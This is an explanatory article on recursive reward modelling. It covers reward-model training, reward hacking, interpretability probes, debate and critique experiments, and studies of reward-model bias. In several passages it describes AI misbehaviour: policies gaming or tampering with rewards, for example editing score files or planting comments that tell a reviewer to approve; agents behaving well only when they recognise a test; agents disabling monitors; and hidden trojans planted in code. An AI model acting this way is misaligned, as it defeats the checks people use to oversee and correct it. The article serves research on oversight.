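# Inspecting reward models and policies from the inside in recursive oversight

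## Recursive reward modelling and what can be inspected in it

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by trial and error. The system acts, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts to earn more reward later. In a video game the score can serve as the reward, but most work that people want done has no score. For example, nobody has a formula that separates sound software from software that only looks sound. Reward modelling instead learns the reward from people's judgements. Recursive reward modelling extends this to work that people cannot judge unaided. People first train AI assistants on easier tasks, and the assistants then help them judge harder ones.

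Leike, Krueger and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind set out recursive reward modelling in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018). They presented it as a research direction and warned that its success was not guaranteed. Such a system contains several neural networks, and people can check each of them in two ways. Behavioural evaluation uses only a network's inputs and outputs, including any reasoning it writes out. Internal inspection means examining the numbers inside the network to learn what it computes. Researchers disagree about whether behavioural evaluation alone is enough for the scheme.

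### Learning a reward from comparisons

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) describes the basic procedure as AI companies use it for language models. People look at outputs, often in pairs, and mark the one they prefer. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, a network that takes in an output and returns a score. They then train a policy, the model that acts or answers, to produce outputs that get high scores. In practice the steps repeat or overlap, so people can keep judging the policy as its behaviour changes.

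The usual way of fitting the scores comes from a statistical model of paired comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. In the version that *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) presents, every item $i$ has a hidden strength $p_i > 0$, and a judge prefers $i$ to $j$ with probability $p_i/(p_i + p_j)$. Writing each strength as $p_i = e^{r_i}$ lets the score $r_i$ be any number, positive or negative. The probability then becomes $\sigma(r_i - r_j)$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. For a language model, let $x$ be a request, $y^w$ the response that the judge preferred and $y^l$ the response that the judge rejected. The loss for this pair, meaning the quantity that training pushes down, appears in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) as

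$$L(x, y^w, y^l) = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y^w) - r(x, y^l)\big).$$

If the reward model gives the preferred response 3 and the rejected one 1, the difference of 2 corresponds to a probability of about 0.88 and a loss of about 0.13. If the scores are swapped, the loss is about 2.13, and training shifts the network's weights to reverse the order.

This formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding the same constant to every score changes nothing. A choice also doesn't show how much better the winner was. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, point out that comparing 10 points with 11 produces the same label as comparing 10 with 100. The loss falls whenever the scores agree with the judge, whether or not the judge was right. Casper and colleagues stress that the reward model approximates people's approval, which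 can differ from quality.

Training adjusts the policy to maximise the average score of its outputs, usually with a regulariser, such as a penalty on how far those outputs diverge from the initial model's.

*OpenReward* (2025) distinguishes scalar reward models, which return a number, from generative ones, which are language models that write out a judgement in words. A generative reward model works internally much like a policy whose task is judging, and some of the inspection tools that suit a single score do not apply to it directly.

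In their 2018 proposal, Leike and colleagues favoured using two networks because the reward model encodes what to achieve and the policy encodes how to achieve it. People can then examine each separately, and Leike and colleagues expected the reward model to be easier to interpret.

### The recursion

Some outcomes defeat an unaided judge. The proposal's examples include machine code, a corporate network, a folded protein, and a new gene in an ecosystem, whose effects arrive late. For such cases it prescribes the following:

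1. People train an agent A1 by ordinary reward modelling, on a task whose outcomes they can judge themselves.
2. A1 helps them judge the outcomes of a harder task. They use these assisted judgements to train a new reward model and, with it, a new agent A2.
3. A2 helps them judge the outcomes of A3's task, and so on. At step *k*, agent A*k*−1 assists in the training of A*k*.

Each round is a level with its own human feedback, reward model and policy. An assistant is a policy that people train at one level to help them at the next. If the harder task is writing a fantasy novel, the assistants might summarise the plot, check the grammar and trace how the characters develop, so that the person giving feedback need not read the whole book. Leike and colleagues also list interpreting the internals of the agent under evaluation as a form of help. Separately, their original proposal names interpretability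 as one of five avenues of research that could give people grounds to trust the trained agents, alongside design choices, testing, formal verification and theoretical guarantees.

Later descriptions are sometimes unclear about which network assists the people giving feedback. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) describes a hierarchy of reward models, each supervised by a higher-level model, with human judgement at the root. *Confirmation bias* (2025) refers to successively more capable reward models. In the original scheme, people give feedback at every level, and the policy trained at one level, not its reward model, assists them at the next. So, unless the levels share weights, a flaw in one level's reward model can reach the next level only through the policy's behaviour and the judgements of the people who rely on it.

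The proposal depends on two assumptions, one of which is that "We can learn user intentions to a sufficiently high accuracy". The proposal supports this assumption on the grounds that most people learn what others want, and that machine learning has done well with other concepts that are hard to define exactly, such as what makes a picture a picture of a cat. Neural networks do badly on inputs unlike their training data and on inputs crafted to fool them, but the proposal treats these as difficulties within the assumption rather than refutations of it.

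The other assumption is that, for many tasks, "evaluation of outcomes is easier than producing the correct behavior". Leike and colleagues support this with an example from computer science. With known methods, it can take exponential time to find a round trip through a network that visits every point exactly once, but anyone can quickly check a proposed route. They note that checking the answer to a yes-or-no question is about as hard as answering it, unless the person also asks for an explanation. The analogy assumes a checker who makes no mistakes, but human checkers make many. Saunders and colleagues (2022), as reported by Casper and colleagues, found that people missed over half of the critical errors in model-written summaries despite having unlimited time.

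The recursion also depends on two conditions that these assumptions don't make explicit. Each assistant's task must be simpler and narrower than the task it helps people judge. Together, the assistants' tasks must also cover everything that matters about the outcome, because the new agent may arbitrarily change any aspect that nobody checks. The proposal leaves open whether small errors at one level grow at the next.

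No one knows how well this would work for present-day agents. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* compares recursive reward modelling with debate, in which AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge, and with process reward models, which score the intermediate steps of a solution. It concludes that it is too early to rank the three for production use.

### A reviewer and a programmer

Two levels are enough to show where things can go wrong. Suppose an assistant, A1, reviews code and an agent, A2, writes it. At level 1, people read pairs of reviews of the same code and choose the better one. At level 2, they read pairs of programs that A2 has written for the same request, alongside A1's reviews, and choose the better program. This gives four objects to inspect.

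| Object | Input | Output | Source of its training signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model 1 | Some code and a review of it | A score for the review | People's choices between reviews |
| A1, the reviewer | Some code | A review | Scores from reward model 1 |
| Reward model 2 | A request and a program | A score for the program | People's choices between programs, with A1's help |
| A2, the programmer | A request | A program | Scores from reward model 2 |

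In practice there may be fewer than four separate networks. Leike and colleagues suggest training the agents jointly, and say the agents might share parameters or be copies of one agent in different roles.

Suppose that the people at level 1 are short of time and tend to choose reviews that sound sure of themselves. Reward model 1 fits their choices, so it scores a confident review above an equally accurate hesitant one. Training on those scores makes A1 overconfident, and it writes "the input handling is correct" where an honest reviewer would write that they could not tell. At level 2, A2 produces a login function that pastes user input straight into a database query, which is a classic security hole. A1 approves it without reservation. The person comparing this program with a safer one trusts the review and picks the unsafe one, perhaps because it is shorter. Reward model 2 fits that label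 and thousands like it, and training on its scores leads A2 to write more code of the same kind.

The story is hypothetical, but parts of it have support. Language models trained on human feedback can sound confident when they are wrong, and Casper and colleagues note that this can lead to better feedback. They also cite Perry and colleagues (2022), who found that people miss security vulnerabilities that AI coding assistants introduce.

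The fault starts as a preference for confident language in reward model 1 and becomes a mistake about database queries in reward model 2. Someone who searched reward model 2 for a bias towards confident language might find nothing, because it scores programs, not reviews. An ordinary accuracy test might not help either. If the test uses more human choices made with the same assistant, those choices contain the same mistake, and reward model 2 will appear to agree with people very well.

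### Reward hacking and the reward-result gap

A1's overconfidence is a case of reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way that the reward's designers did not intend. The definition refers to intention because surprising behaviour is often welcome. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo turned a game in its favour with a move that no human would have recommended. A training method has to allow moves like that while preventing exploits, but nobody can tell the two apart from the score alone.

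Reward hacking comes in two forms. In reward gaming, the reward function gives a high score to bad behaviour and the policy exploits this. A1's hollow assurances and A2's unsafe queries are both examples. In reward tampering, the policy interferes with the process that produces the reward: the feedback, the observations that the reward model receives, the code that runs it, or the memory that holds the score. A2 would be tampering if it found and edited the file in which the training program stores its scores. A comment in A2's code that instructs the reviewing assistant to approve is closer to the border between the two forms, because it works by corrupting the feedback from which reward model 2 learns. A more accurate reward model would in principle end gaming, but preventing tampering requires secure software, hardware and feedback channels.

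In the best-known early demonstration of gaming a learned reward, Ibarz and colleagues trained agents to play nine Atari games without access to the score. Their reward model was a small network that took screen images as input and learned from comparisons between clips of about 1.7 seconds, with up to 6,800 labels per run. In most runs, a program with access to the true score supplied the labels instead of a person, so the researchers could compare the learned reward with the real one. The reward model normally kept learning while the agent played, but in one test the researchers froze the reward model from the most successful run of each game and trained a new agent on it from scratch. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agent did much worse than agents trained with continuing feedback. The published training curves, one run for each of these games, show the reward model's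 score rising while the true game score collapses.

These networks were tiny by present standards, and the curves are more illustrative than statistical. Still, the frozen reward models had already been used to train successful agents, and their flaws mattered once a new agent could optimise against them with nobody correcting the scores. Ibarz and colleagues found persistent hacking only when feedback was frozen. With live feedback, the labeller could mark an exploit down once it appeared often enough in the agent's play. This works as long as the labeller recognises the exploit. The Atari labeller could usually go by the true score, whereas the person reading A2's code has to go by A1's review.

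A policy can also go wrong when its reward model is good. The reward-result gap is the difference between the reward model and the objective that the trained policy appears to pursue. Even if reward model 2 gave the unsafe login function a low score, A2 might still write it because it had few login tasks in training, explored too little to find the safe version, or stalled early in training. Leike and colleagues define the apparent objective using a perfect version of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function that would explain observed behaviour. In practice, many reward functions fit the same behaviour, including one that assigns zero to everything, so observing what A2 does is not enough to determine the gap.

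### Tools for looking inside

All the tools start from activations. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. An activation is the vector of numbers, often thousands long, that the network computes at a given layer for a given input. The last step turns the final activation into probabilities for the next token in a policy, and into the score in a scalar reward model. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, a software library for inspecting reward models, writes the reward model's last step as $r = w_r^{\top} h + b_r$. The model multiplies each number in the final activation $h$ by a fixed weight, adds up the results, and adds a constant.

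A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property from activations. To build one for A1, they might collect many of its reviews, label each by whether its verdict on the code was correct, and train the probe to predict the label from A1's activations as it wrote the review. The method needs good labels and can find only what someone thought to label. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) caution in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that a probe detects correlation, so it may succeed on information in the activations that the network does not use.

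Researchers can use a sparse autoencoder without choosing a property in advance. It is a second, smaller network with two layers. The encoder turns an activation $h$ into a long list of feature strengths, nearly all zero, and the decoder approximately rebuilds $h$ from the nonzero ones: $h \approx \sum_i f_i d_i + b$, where $f_i$ is the strength of feature $i$, $d_i$ is its direction and $b$ is a constant vector. The list can be longer than the activation, on the hypothesis that networks represent more concepts than they have dimensions and use only a few at a time. Researchers then look at the texts on which a feature is strongest and try to work out what it represents. In reward model 1, they might hope to find a feature for confident wording.

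Attribution divides a score among the parts of the network that add to it, without changing the network. Each layer adds its output to a running total, so the final activation is a sum of contributions. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains that, for language models in general, one can calculate how much each contribution moves the output, up to a normalisation step. In a reward model, the output is the score. The same calculation works approximately for the features of a sparse autoencoder, because the autoencoder only approximately reconstructs the activation. This kind of attribution measures a part's direct contribution to the score, but not its effect through later layers.

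Activation patching tests what causes a network's output. The researcher runs the network on one input, replaces a chosen activation with the corresponding one from a different input, and measures how the output changes. In an example from Sharkey and colleagues, the researcher inserts activations from a prompt about the capital of Italy into a run on a prompt about the capital of France, and checks whether the answer moves from Paris towards Rome. Reward models suit this method because their training data already consist of matched pairs. Given a confident and a hesitant review of the same code, a researcher can copy a single layer's activations from one run into the other and measure how far the score moves towards that of the first review.

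## The case for judging by behaviour alone

Recursive reward modelling can run without any of these tools. Leike and colleagues defined success by whether a policy behaves as the user intends, so people give feedback on outcomes. People may also give feedback on the thinking that led to an outcome, but this is optional, and Leike and colleagues warned that it could be hard if the policy isn't very interpretable. They expected agents trained to imitate an expert's reasoning step by step to be easier to interpret and trust than agents trained with their scheme, but thought imitation might not be economically competitive.

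In the code example, people would judge A2 by its programs. Users of a login function need it to keep attackers out, and A2's activations matter to them only if those activations affect a program it writes. On this view, any fault worth worrying about must eventually appear in an output, and the practical problem is to recognise it there, preferably before it does damage.

### Assistants, live feedback and red teams

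Jan Leike, the proposal's first author, later defended it in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), an essay about OpenAI's alignment work. He again relies on evaluation being easier than production, which would give a person with an assistant an advantage over an AI system about as capable as the assistant. One of his examples is the machine learning conference NeurIPS, where writing a paper takes perhaps 1,000 hours and reviewing one takes about 12, yet review committees agreed on 77% of decisions to accept or reject. But agreement doesn't show that the decisions were correct, and two committees that each reject most papers will often agree by chance.

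Leike also gives exceptions, one of which closely resembles A2's task. Reviewers who suspect that a program contains a trojan can't just run it to see what happens. He concedes that rewriting the program from scratch could then be easier than finding the hidden flaw.

Leike's answer to a related problem helps here. Suppose an agent writes code that works only if a certain number is prime, and the agent has a reliable hunch that it is but can't prove it. The assistant points out that the evidence is missing, and people reject the code, whether the hunch was right or the agent was trying to sneak in a bug. The evaluators can reject flawed code without finding the flaw, because they only have to notice that nobody has shown the code is sound. They lose some good programs this way, and Leike accepts that the loss could be substantial.

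Leike and colleagues also recommend that people keep giving feedback while the policy trains, because agents in the Atari experiments exploited frozen reward models. Asking people about everything would be impractical, so ideally the agent would help decide when it needs feedback, for instance by estimating its own uncertainty. In his essay, Leike argues that even after deployment, people should always have some chance of checking what a highly capable system does. He thinks this could also deal with policies that go wrong under a good reward model. If people can still trust the reward model on the new tasks, low scores will reveal the bad behaviour, and people can retrain the policy without knowing what happened inside it.

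A little arithmetic shows how far random checks can go. Suppose people check each output with probability $p$ and, when they check, recognise a certain fault with probability $d$. If the fault occurs $n$ times and the checks are independent, the chance of catching it at least once is

$$1 - (1 - pd)^n.$$

If people check 1% of A2's programs and have a 50% chance of recognising an unsafe query, they have a 78% chance of catching at least one of 300 unsafe programs. They have only a 0.5% chance of catching a fault that occurs once. If A1's assurances always convince people that unsafe queries are fine, the chance of recognising one, $d$, is zero, and no amount of checking helps.

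To find rare faults earlier, Leike and colleagues propose training agents to attack the reward model, much as companies employ red teams to break into their own systems. These agents would look for outputs that score well but shouldn't, and for the smallest change to an input that leads to an unacceptable outcome. People would review what the agents find and add it to the training data. Against reward model 2, an attacker might write programs with known security holes and vary their style until one scored highly. Leike and colleagues' main worry is that fixing everything the attackers find may take more human feedback than people can provide.

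### Experiments with critics and debaters

In 2022, Saunders and colleagues trained language models to write critiques of summaries. People who read the critiques found about 50% more flaws than people working alone, which was early evidence that assistance helps and also showed how many errors people miss. Leike found the effect surprisingly strong, because the model wasn't superhuman and the task wasn't hard for people. He suggested that one explanation was that the labellers may not have been very careful.

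The same work compared how well a model could classify answers as flawed with how well its written critiques identified the flaws. A large gap would mean that the model can detect problems it doesn't mention. The gap was surprisingly small, but it did not shrink in larger models, which Leike called worrying. Researchers can measure this gap from outputs alone, so behavioural tests can partly check whether a model is withholding something.

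Critiques may become too hard for people to judge. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) starts from the hypothesis that criticising a critique is easier than writing one. In the first experiments, people evaluated other people's answers, then critiques of those answers, then critiques of the critiques. The researchers compared accuracy, completion time and confidence at similar levels of effort, and found that higher-order critiques made evaluation more effective than judging the answer directly. They then tested longer chains, people judging chains of critiques written by AI, and AI systems judging one another. In the code example, a person would read a critique of A1's review and wouldn't have to check the login function line by line. That saves work, but if every critic in the chain overlooks the unsafe query, the person at the end has no evidence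 of it.

Debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, is meant to avoid this by giving someone a reason to look for the flaw. The human judge picks the debater who contributed the most true and useful statements. Leike and colleagues note that the method depends on it being easier to tell the truth than to lie. For A2's login function, one reviewer would argue that the code is safe and another that it isn't, and the second would gain by pointing to the database query.

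The experiment closest to reward modelling is in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), where a weaker judge labels a stronger model's answers and the labels serve as rewards. The researchers compared debate with showing the judge only the answer, and with consultancy, in which a single AI adviser argues for one side. They concluded that debate helps the weaker judge reward the stronger model.

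*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) is less encouraging about AI judges. A judge may be right after a debate because it was right before, so the researchers arranged for about half the judges to start with a correct belief and half with a wrong one, and counted changes of mind in both directions. Debate corrected people but not weaker AI models, and lower confidence went with a larger benefit. The two papers may not conflict, since debate could improve a judge's labels on average and still fail to shift a judge that starts out wrong. The second case matters more for the code example, because if an AI judge shares A1's mistaken view of database queries, a debate helps only if it changes that view.

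The same caution applies to *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025). People with mainstream or sceptical beliefs about COVID-19 judged factual claims about it, as did language models given personas with matching backgrounds and beliefs. With debate, the language models judged 78.5% of claims correctly and the people 70.1%. This shows that AI judges can do well on such questions, but some of their advantage may come from what they learned about COVID-19 in training rather than from the debate.

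People are harder to help when they already have an answer that is usually right. *Confirmation bias* reports two studies of this situation. In one, people talked freely with an AI system, and some first had to consider its arguments for both possible answers. In the other, people checked long answers from a 2023 version of GPT-4 by searching online, and half also received guidance from the same model on how to research its claims. The researchers concluded that it is hard to give such judges useful help. The person at level 2 is in a similar position, since A1's reviews are mostly right.

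*Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) tested whether language models could tell if correct and buggy programs met their requirements, using three styles of prompt. More elaborate prompts can make the models criticise correct code too much, or defend a wrong verdict with a persuasive explanation that doesn't reflect how they reached it. An anxious A1 would therefore be no safer than an overconfident one, because it would push people to reject good programs and its stated reasons would not reliably show them when to ignore it.

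### What a reward model's scores reveal

Besides judging answers and programs, people can test the reward model itself. A scalar reward model assigns a number to any text, including texts that no sensible policy would write, so researchers can easily test it on thousands of strange inputs.

Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, took this to its limit. They chose ten open reward models with between 2 and 27 billion parameters, nine of them from the top twenty on RewardBench, a public leaderboard. All ten derive from Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama language models. The researchers gave each model the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and recorded its score for every token in its vocabulary as a reply, about 256,000 tokens for Gemma and 128,000 for Llama 3. This method uses only inputs and outputs, so it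 is a behavioural evaluation, despite the word "interpretability" in the title.

Two models from the same developer gave very different rankings. The Gemma-based model ranked "LOVE" highest and mostly slurs and words for violence lowest, while the Llama-based model ranked "freedom" highest and mostly fragments of computer code lowest. Both gave very low scores to words for some minority groups, including "blacks" and "homosexuals". The researchers suspect such words appeared disproportionately often in responses the training data marked as unsafe or rejected. The models had all done well on the leaderboard, and a developer could not have learned of these problems from their ranks.

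The researchers then had the models score replies to a question asking for the worst thing ever. Some replies, such as "depends" and "impossible", scored well on both questions, so the new ranking was not simply the old one reversed. On the positive question, scores usually varied more with how positive a word was than with how negative it was. On the negative question this pattern reversed on average, though only five of the ten models showed the reversal. The people who supply training data normally pick the better of two responses, and the researchers think this may leave reward models less sensitive to differences among bad ones. Common words also tended to score higher than rare ones. After the researchers allowed for how positive or negative each word was, this still held for eight of the ten models on the "worst" question, but for only two on the "best" question.

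To compare the scores with human opinion, Christian and colleagues used 1.8 million choices between things, people and concepts that 12,515 people had made on a website. They measured agreement with Kendall's $\tau$, which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share that they put in opposite orders. Agreement between people and reward models averaged 0.29, which, ignoring ties, means that they put about 64% of pairs in the same order. Agreement between different reward models averaged 0.55, or about 78% of pairs. The people on the site ranked "Universe" first and "Black people" about 203rd, while the models ranked them 320th and 6,591st on average. Visitors to one website don't represent humanity, and they saw pictures and a slightly different question than the models did. Even so, the reward models agreed with one another considerably more than with these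 people, so checking one reward model against another could miss errors that they share.

One-word replies are much simpler than a login function. For longer replies, the researchers used a search method that does use the network's gradients, which measure how the score responds to small changes in the input, and found similar biases.

The split between love and freedom was part of a wider pattern. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested the ten reward models again with 54 questions and word lists that psychologists had validated. One list separates words for agency, such as "success" and "skills", from words for communion, such as "friends" and "relationships". For positive questions, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than the Gemma-based models did. For negative questions, the pattern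 reversed. The differences were medium-sized, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations.

Developers usually make a reward model by taking an existing language model and training it further on human choices. The researchers therefore looked at how probable the original Gemma and Llama models found the same words, and saw the same split. They also used a result from the theory of reinforcement learning. If training maximises a reward $r$ with a penalty for moving away from a starting model $\pi_{\text{base}}$, the ideal final policy is

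$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z_x}\, \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}.$$

Here $x$ is the question, $y$ the reply, $\beta$ a number that is larger when the penalty is weaker, and $Z_x$ a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \frac{1}{\beta}\left[\log \frac{\pi_r(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)} + \log Z_x\right].$$

Anyone can therefore take two language models and work out what reward would have turned one into the other. For a given question, $Z_x$ is the same for every reply, so only the ratio of the two models' probabilities affects the ranking. The ratio alone gives extreme values for junk tokens that neither model would ever produce, so Christian and colleagues multiplied the log ratio by the average of the two probabilities. On this measure, the reward that would turn a small Gemma model into a small Llama model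 ranks "Freedom" first among more than 85,000 tokens and "Love" second from last, just above a formatting symbol. "Freedom" ranked above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Gemma and Llama models they tried.

The difference might come from how the reward models were trained by their developers rather than from the starting model. So the researchers trained their own, using identical data and settings and changing only the starting model. On a dataset of about 77,000 human choices, the gap between Gemma and Llama narrowed early, settled about a third of the way through training, and never closed. On another dataset, about 100,000 choices removed most of the gap. But more data doesn't always remove it. Reward models built on Qwen, a third family, still differed from the other two after 100,000 choices. Two existing reward models also showed a large gap after more than 630,000, though their developers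 had used a training method that may preserve more of the starting model.

This result supports the behavioural case, because the researchers found a bias, traced it to its source and tested the cause without examining any activations. It also matters to anyone building a recursion, because reward models 1 and 2 would probably be built from the same language model and so start with the same biases. The experiments can't show how the bias passes from the language model into the score. Christian and colleagues write that finding this out will require tools for inspecting the model's internals.

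### Testing reasons for a score

A ranking of words doesn't explain why one full response scores higher than another. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to propose such explanations and checks them by editing the responses. Given two responses to the same request, the explainer names a feature found only in the higher-scoring one. A second language model then adds the feature to the lower-scoring response, which should raise its score, and removes it from the higher-scoring response, which should lower its score. The explanation passes only if both scores move as predicted.

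In one example, the task is to solve $2v - 24 + 26 = 0$, which gives $v = -1$. Two wrong responses were compared. One worked through numbered steps to $v = 24$ and scored 4.81, while the other just stated $v = 4$ and scored 2.39. The explainer's hypothesis was that the reward model favours step-by-step solutions. Adding steps to the short response raised its score by 1.31, and removing them from the long one lowered its score by 3.59. On this request, at least, showing steps raised the score even though the working was wrong.

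The explainer first learned to imitate explanations from GPT-4o. The researchers then trained it on the results of the edits, treating explanations that passed both tests as better than those that didn't. They evaluated it on 300 new pairs of responses, with three explanations for each pair, and compared it with GPT-4o and with an older method that picks from a fixed list of features. The results for one of three reward models, with the best-performing explainer, were as follows.

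| Source of the explanation | Adding the feature raised the score | Removing it lowered the score | Both | Explanation predicted which response scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed list of features | 27.4% | 28.3% | 21.1% | 74.5% |
| GPT-4o | 45.6% | 43.5% | 35.6% | 74.6% |
| RewardExplainer, first stage only | 45.0% | 42.5% | 32.3% | 73.6% |
| RewardExplainer, both stages | 65.3% | 58.6% | 48.4% | 91.6% |

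No more than 48.4% of any explainer's explanations passed both edits on any reward model. About a quarter would pass if the edits moved scores up or down at random, so this is a real but modest improvement over chance. The last column shows that a plausible explanation can predict the winner nine times out of ten and still fail when someone changes the feature it names.

The edits also don't always isolate a single change. In one example, the editor added a question asking which kind of wave the user meant, and the score rose. But the new question replaced an irrelevant one about waves on the moon, and removing that question could also have raised the score.

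Still, the method can find the kind of fault that started the trouble with A1. From 50 pairs of responses, He and colleagues identified six possible ways of gaming a reward model called RM-Mistral-7B. These included padding, repeating the user's details back to them, and using assertive wording, such as "you should expect" instead of "you can expect". A developer could run the same procedure on reward model 1 using only its scores, and might well learn that it rewards confident reviews.

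The researchers then tried to repair the reward models. They took pairs that people had already judged, rewrote the worse response to include one of the six features, and trained the reward model to keep preferring the better response. On a test of resistance to reward hacking, RM-Mistral-7B improved from 70.2% to 78.7%. Training on the same amount of ordinary preference data brought it to 76.2%, so most of that gain didn't depend on the explanations. The explanations made more difference on a test of biases in judging, where the score rose from 69.0% to 74.5%, compared with 70.1% using ordinary data. Another of the three reward models, which started stronger, gained only about one point on each test.

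### Untested inputs and recognised tests

Exhaustive testing is impractical even for three-token replies. A vocabulary of 256,000 tokens allows about 66 billion two-token replies and 17 quadrillion three-token replies. Scoring all the three-token replies at a million a second would take more than 500 years, and a short login function runs to dozens of tokens. Every practical test therefore depends on which inputs someone chooses. RewardExplainer doesn't need a list of suspected biases, but it can find only differences that appear in the responses it receives. Someone must then recognise which of those differences are faults. The explanation "Builds the query directly from user input" would alarm a security engineer, but many other people would think it harmless.

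Leike points out that inputs designed to mislead may be much harder to evaluate than ordinary ones. His example is a malicious AI system writing code that trains another model. An attacker can plant a hidden weakness in a model just by controlling the random numbers used in its training. Without knowing this trick, an evaluator reading the code will find nothing wrong, and a red team won't check the random numbers.

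A policy might also behave well only when it recognises a test. Leike and colleagues list this among the problems that any solution must address, noting that an agent may have an incentive to cheat when nobody is supervising it and to disable the systems that monitor it. For example, one version of A2 might always write safe queries, while another writes them only when a request looks like part of an evaluation. Both would get the same results on any number of recognisable tests.

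Evaluators can make it harder for A2 to recognise a test. A third party can keep a set of tests secret, as Leike and colleagues suggest, and people can check random samples of the real work, so that there is no separate test to recognise. Random checks are probably the better defence, but they work only if people can identify an unsafe program. They will also usually miss a policy that misbehaves only once, on a request that matters. Leike himself writes that better interpretability tools could help a lot when a model has relevant knowledge that its answers don't reveal, because they might give people more direct access to it.

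## The case for inspecting the reward model, and how its score is taken apart

The reward model is a natural place to start inspecting, because its faults come before the policy's. In the code example, a developer who found that reward model 1 preferred confident reviews could have corrected that preference before it made A1 overconfident.

Leike and colleagues argued that training the reward model and the policy separately lets people decide how far to trust each one. Someone who understands the reward model knows what training pushes the policy towards, though the policy can still go wrong even if the reward model is sound. They expected the reward model to be easier to interpret and debug than the policy because they assumed that evaluating outcomes is easier than producing the right behaviour.

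They suggested checking a reward model against people's feedback. As an illustration, they plotted the learned reward against the true score in nine games from the Atari experiments. The two agreed well in Beamrider, Hero and Q\*bert, and badly in Private Eye, Breakout and Montezuma's Revenge. But a new agent also exploited a frozen reward model in Hero, so good agreement on the plotted play did not rule out errors that a different agent could find.

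Another way to test a reward model is to train a policy on it and watch how the policy behaves, but a bad result is hard to interpret. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, point out that the reward may be wrong, or the policy may have failed to learn from a good reward. Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, add that training a policy can take a lot of compute. Using the reward in several environments would mean training a policy in each one.

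Michaud and colleagues also give their own reason to expect reward models to be simpler. They borrow an example from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which a friend drives him to the airport in an unfamiliar city. He can't predict any of the turns, but he can predict the destination. Similarly, a goal can be simple even when the means of reaching it are complicated. Michaud and colleagues expect human objectives to become more complex slowly or not at all, while agents become more complex quickly, so the advantage of inspecting the reward would grow over time.

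### Easier tasks and readable networks

A network trained on an easier task is not necessarily easier to read. Leike and colleagues allow "easier" to mean less labour, fewer insights or lower computational difficulty. None of these describes how a trained network stores and combines information.

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) reverse-engineered how three mid-sized language models add numbers. They found that the models represent numbers along a generalised helix, roughly a spiral in the space of activations, and propose that the models add two numbers by manipulating their helices to produce the helix for the answer. The mechanism was strange for such a simple task, but the researchers were able to work it out.

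Developers also usually adapt present-day reward models from language models, rather than building small networks for judging. Skywork-Reward, an open reward model built on Meta's Llama, has 32 layers, and its activations are 4,096 numbers long. A policy built on the same language model would have the same number of layers and the same width. Starting from a larger language model may not remove the biases that reward models inherit. When Christian and colleagues compared language models of different sizes, the gap between "Freedom" and "Love" almost always widened as the models grew.

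The recursion adds another difficulty because reward model 2 doesn't receive the reviews from A1 that make judging manageable for people at level 2. To predict people's choices, it has to detect for itself whatever the reviews pointed out. Evaluation may therefore be easy for a person with an assistant but hard for the network that learns to reproduce the person's judgement.

Because of these objections, the 2018 argument can't settle whether reward models are easier or harder to read than policies, though the objections don't show that they are harder. Researchers have to examine actual reward models to find out.

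### Early studies of small reward functions

Michaud and colleagues were, to their knowledge, the first to apply interpretability methods for neural networks to reward functions. In the simplest of their three methods, they calculated how sensitive the reward was to each pixel of the input. For larger images, they blurred one region at a time and recorded how much the reward changed. They then tested their guesses on inputs they made by hand.

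Their clearest example is a small grid in which an agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching a goal square and 0 otherwise. The goal appears at random in the top left or bottom right corner. The researchers trained a network to predict the reward from two images, taken before and after each step. The correct rule is to find the goal in the "before" image and check whether the agent covers it in the "after" image. But the network was sensitive almost entirely to the "after" image. They guessed that it had learned to return 0 if a goal was visible anywhere in that image and 1 if not. This shortcut works in the original grid because the goal disappears from view only when the agent is standing on it.

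The handmade inputs supported the guess. With the goal removed, the network returned nearly 1. With two goals, one of them under the agent, it returned nearly 0, although the right answer was 1. With many goals, it returned a large negative number.

In the Atari game Seaquest, the reward network relied most consistently on the score display. It could predict the reward from a change in the digits alone. A network trained on Breakout mostly used the position of the ball. The researchers traced the difference to when the display updates, which is immediately in Seaquest but one step after the point in Breakout.

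In both experiments the networks learned from the exact true reward on an expert's play, not from people's choices, so human error can't explain the shortcuts. Their rewards were nearly correct on the kind of play they had learned from, so they would have passed an ordinary accuracy test. The handmade inputs were a behavioural test that someone could have tried without looking inside the networks, but the researchers used the sensitivity maps to work out which inputs were worth making.

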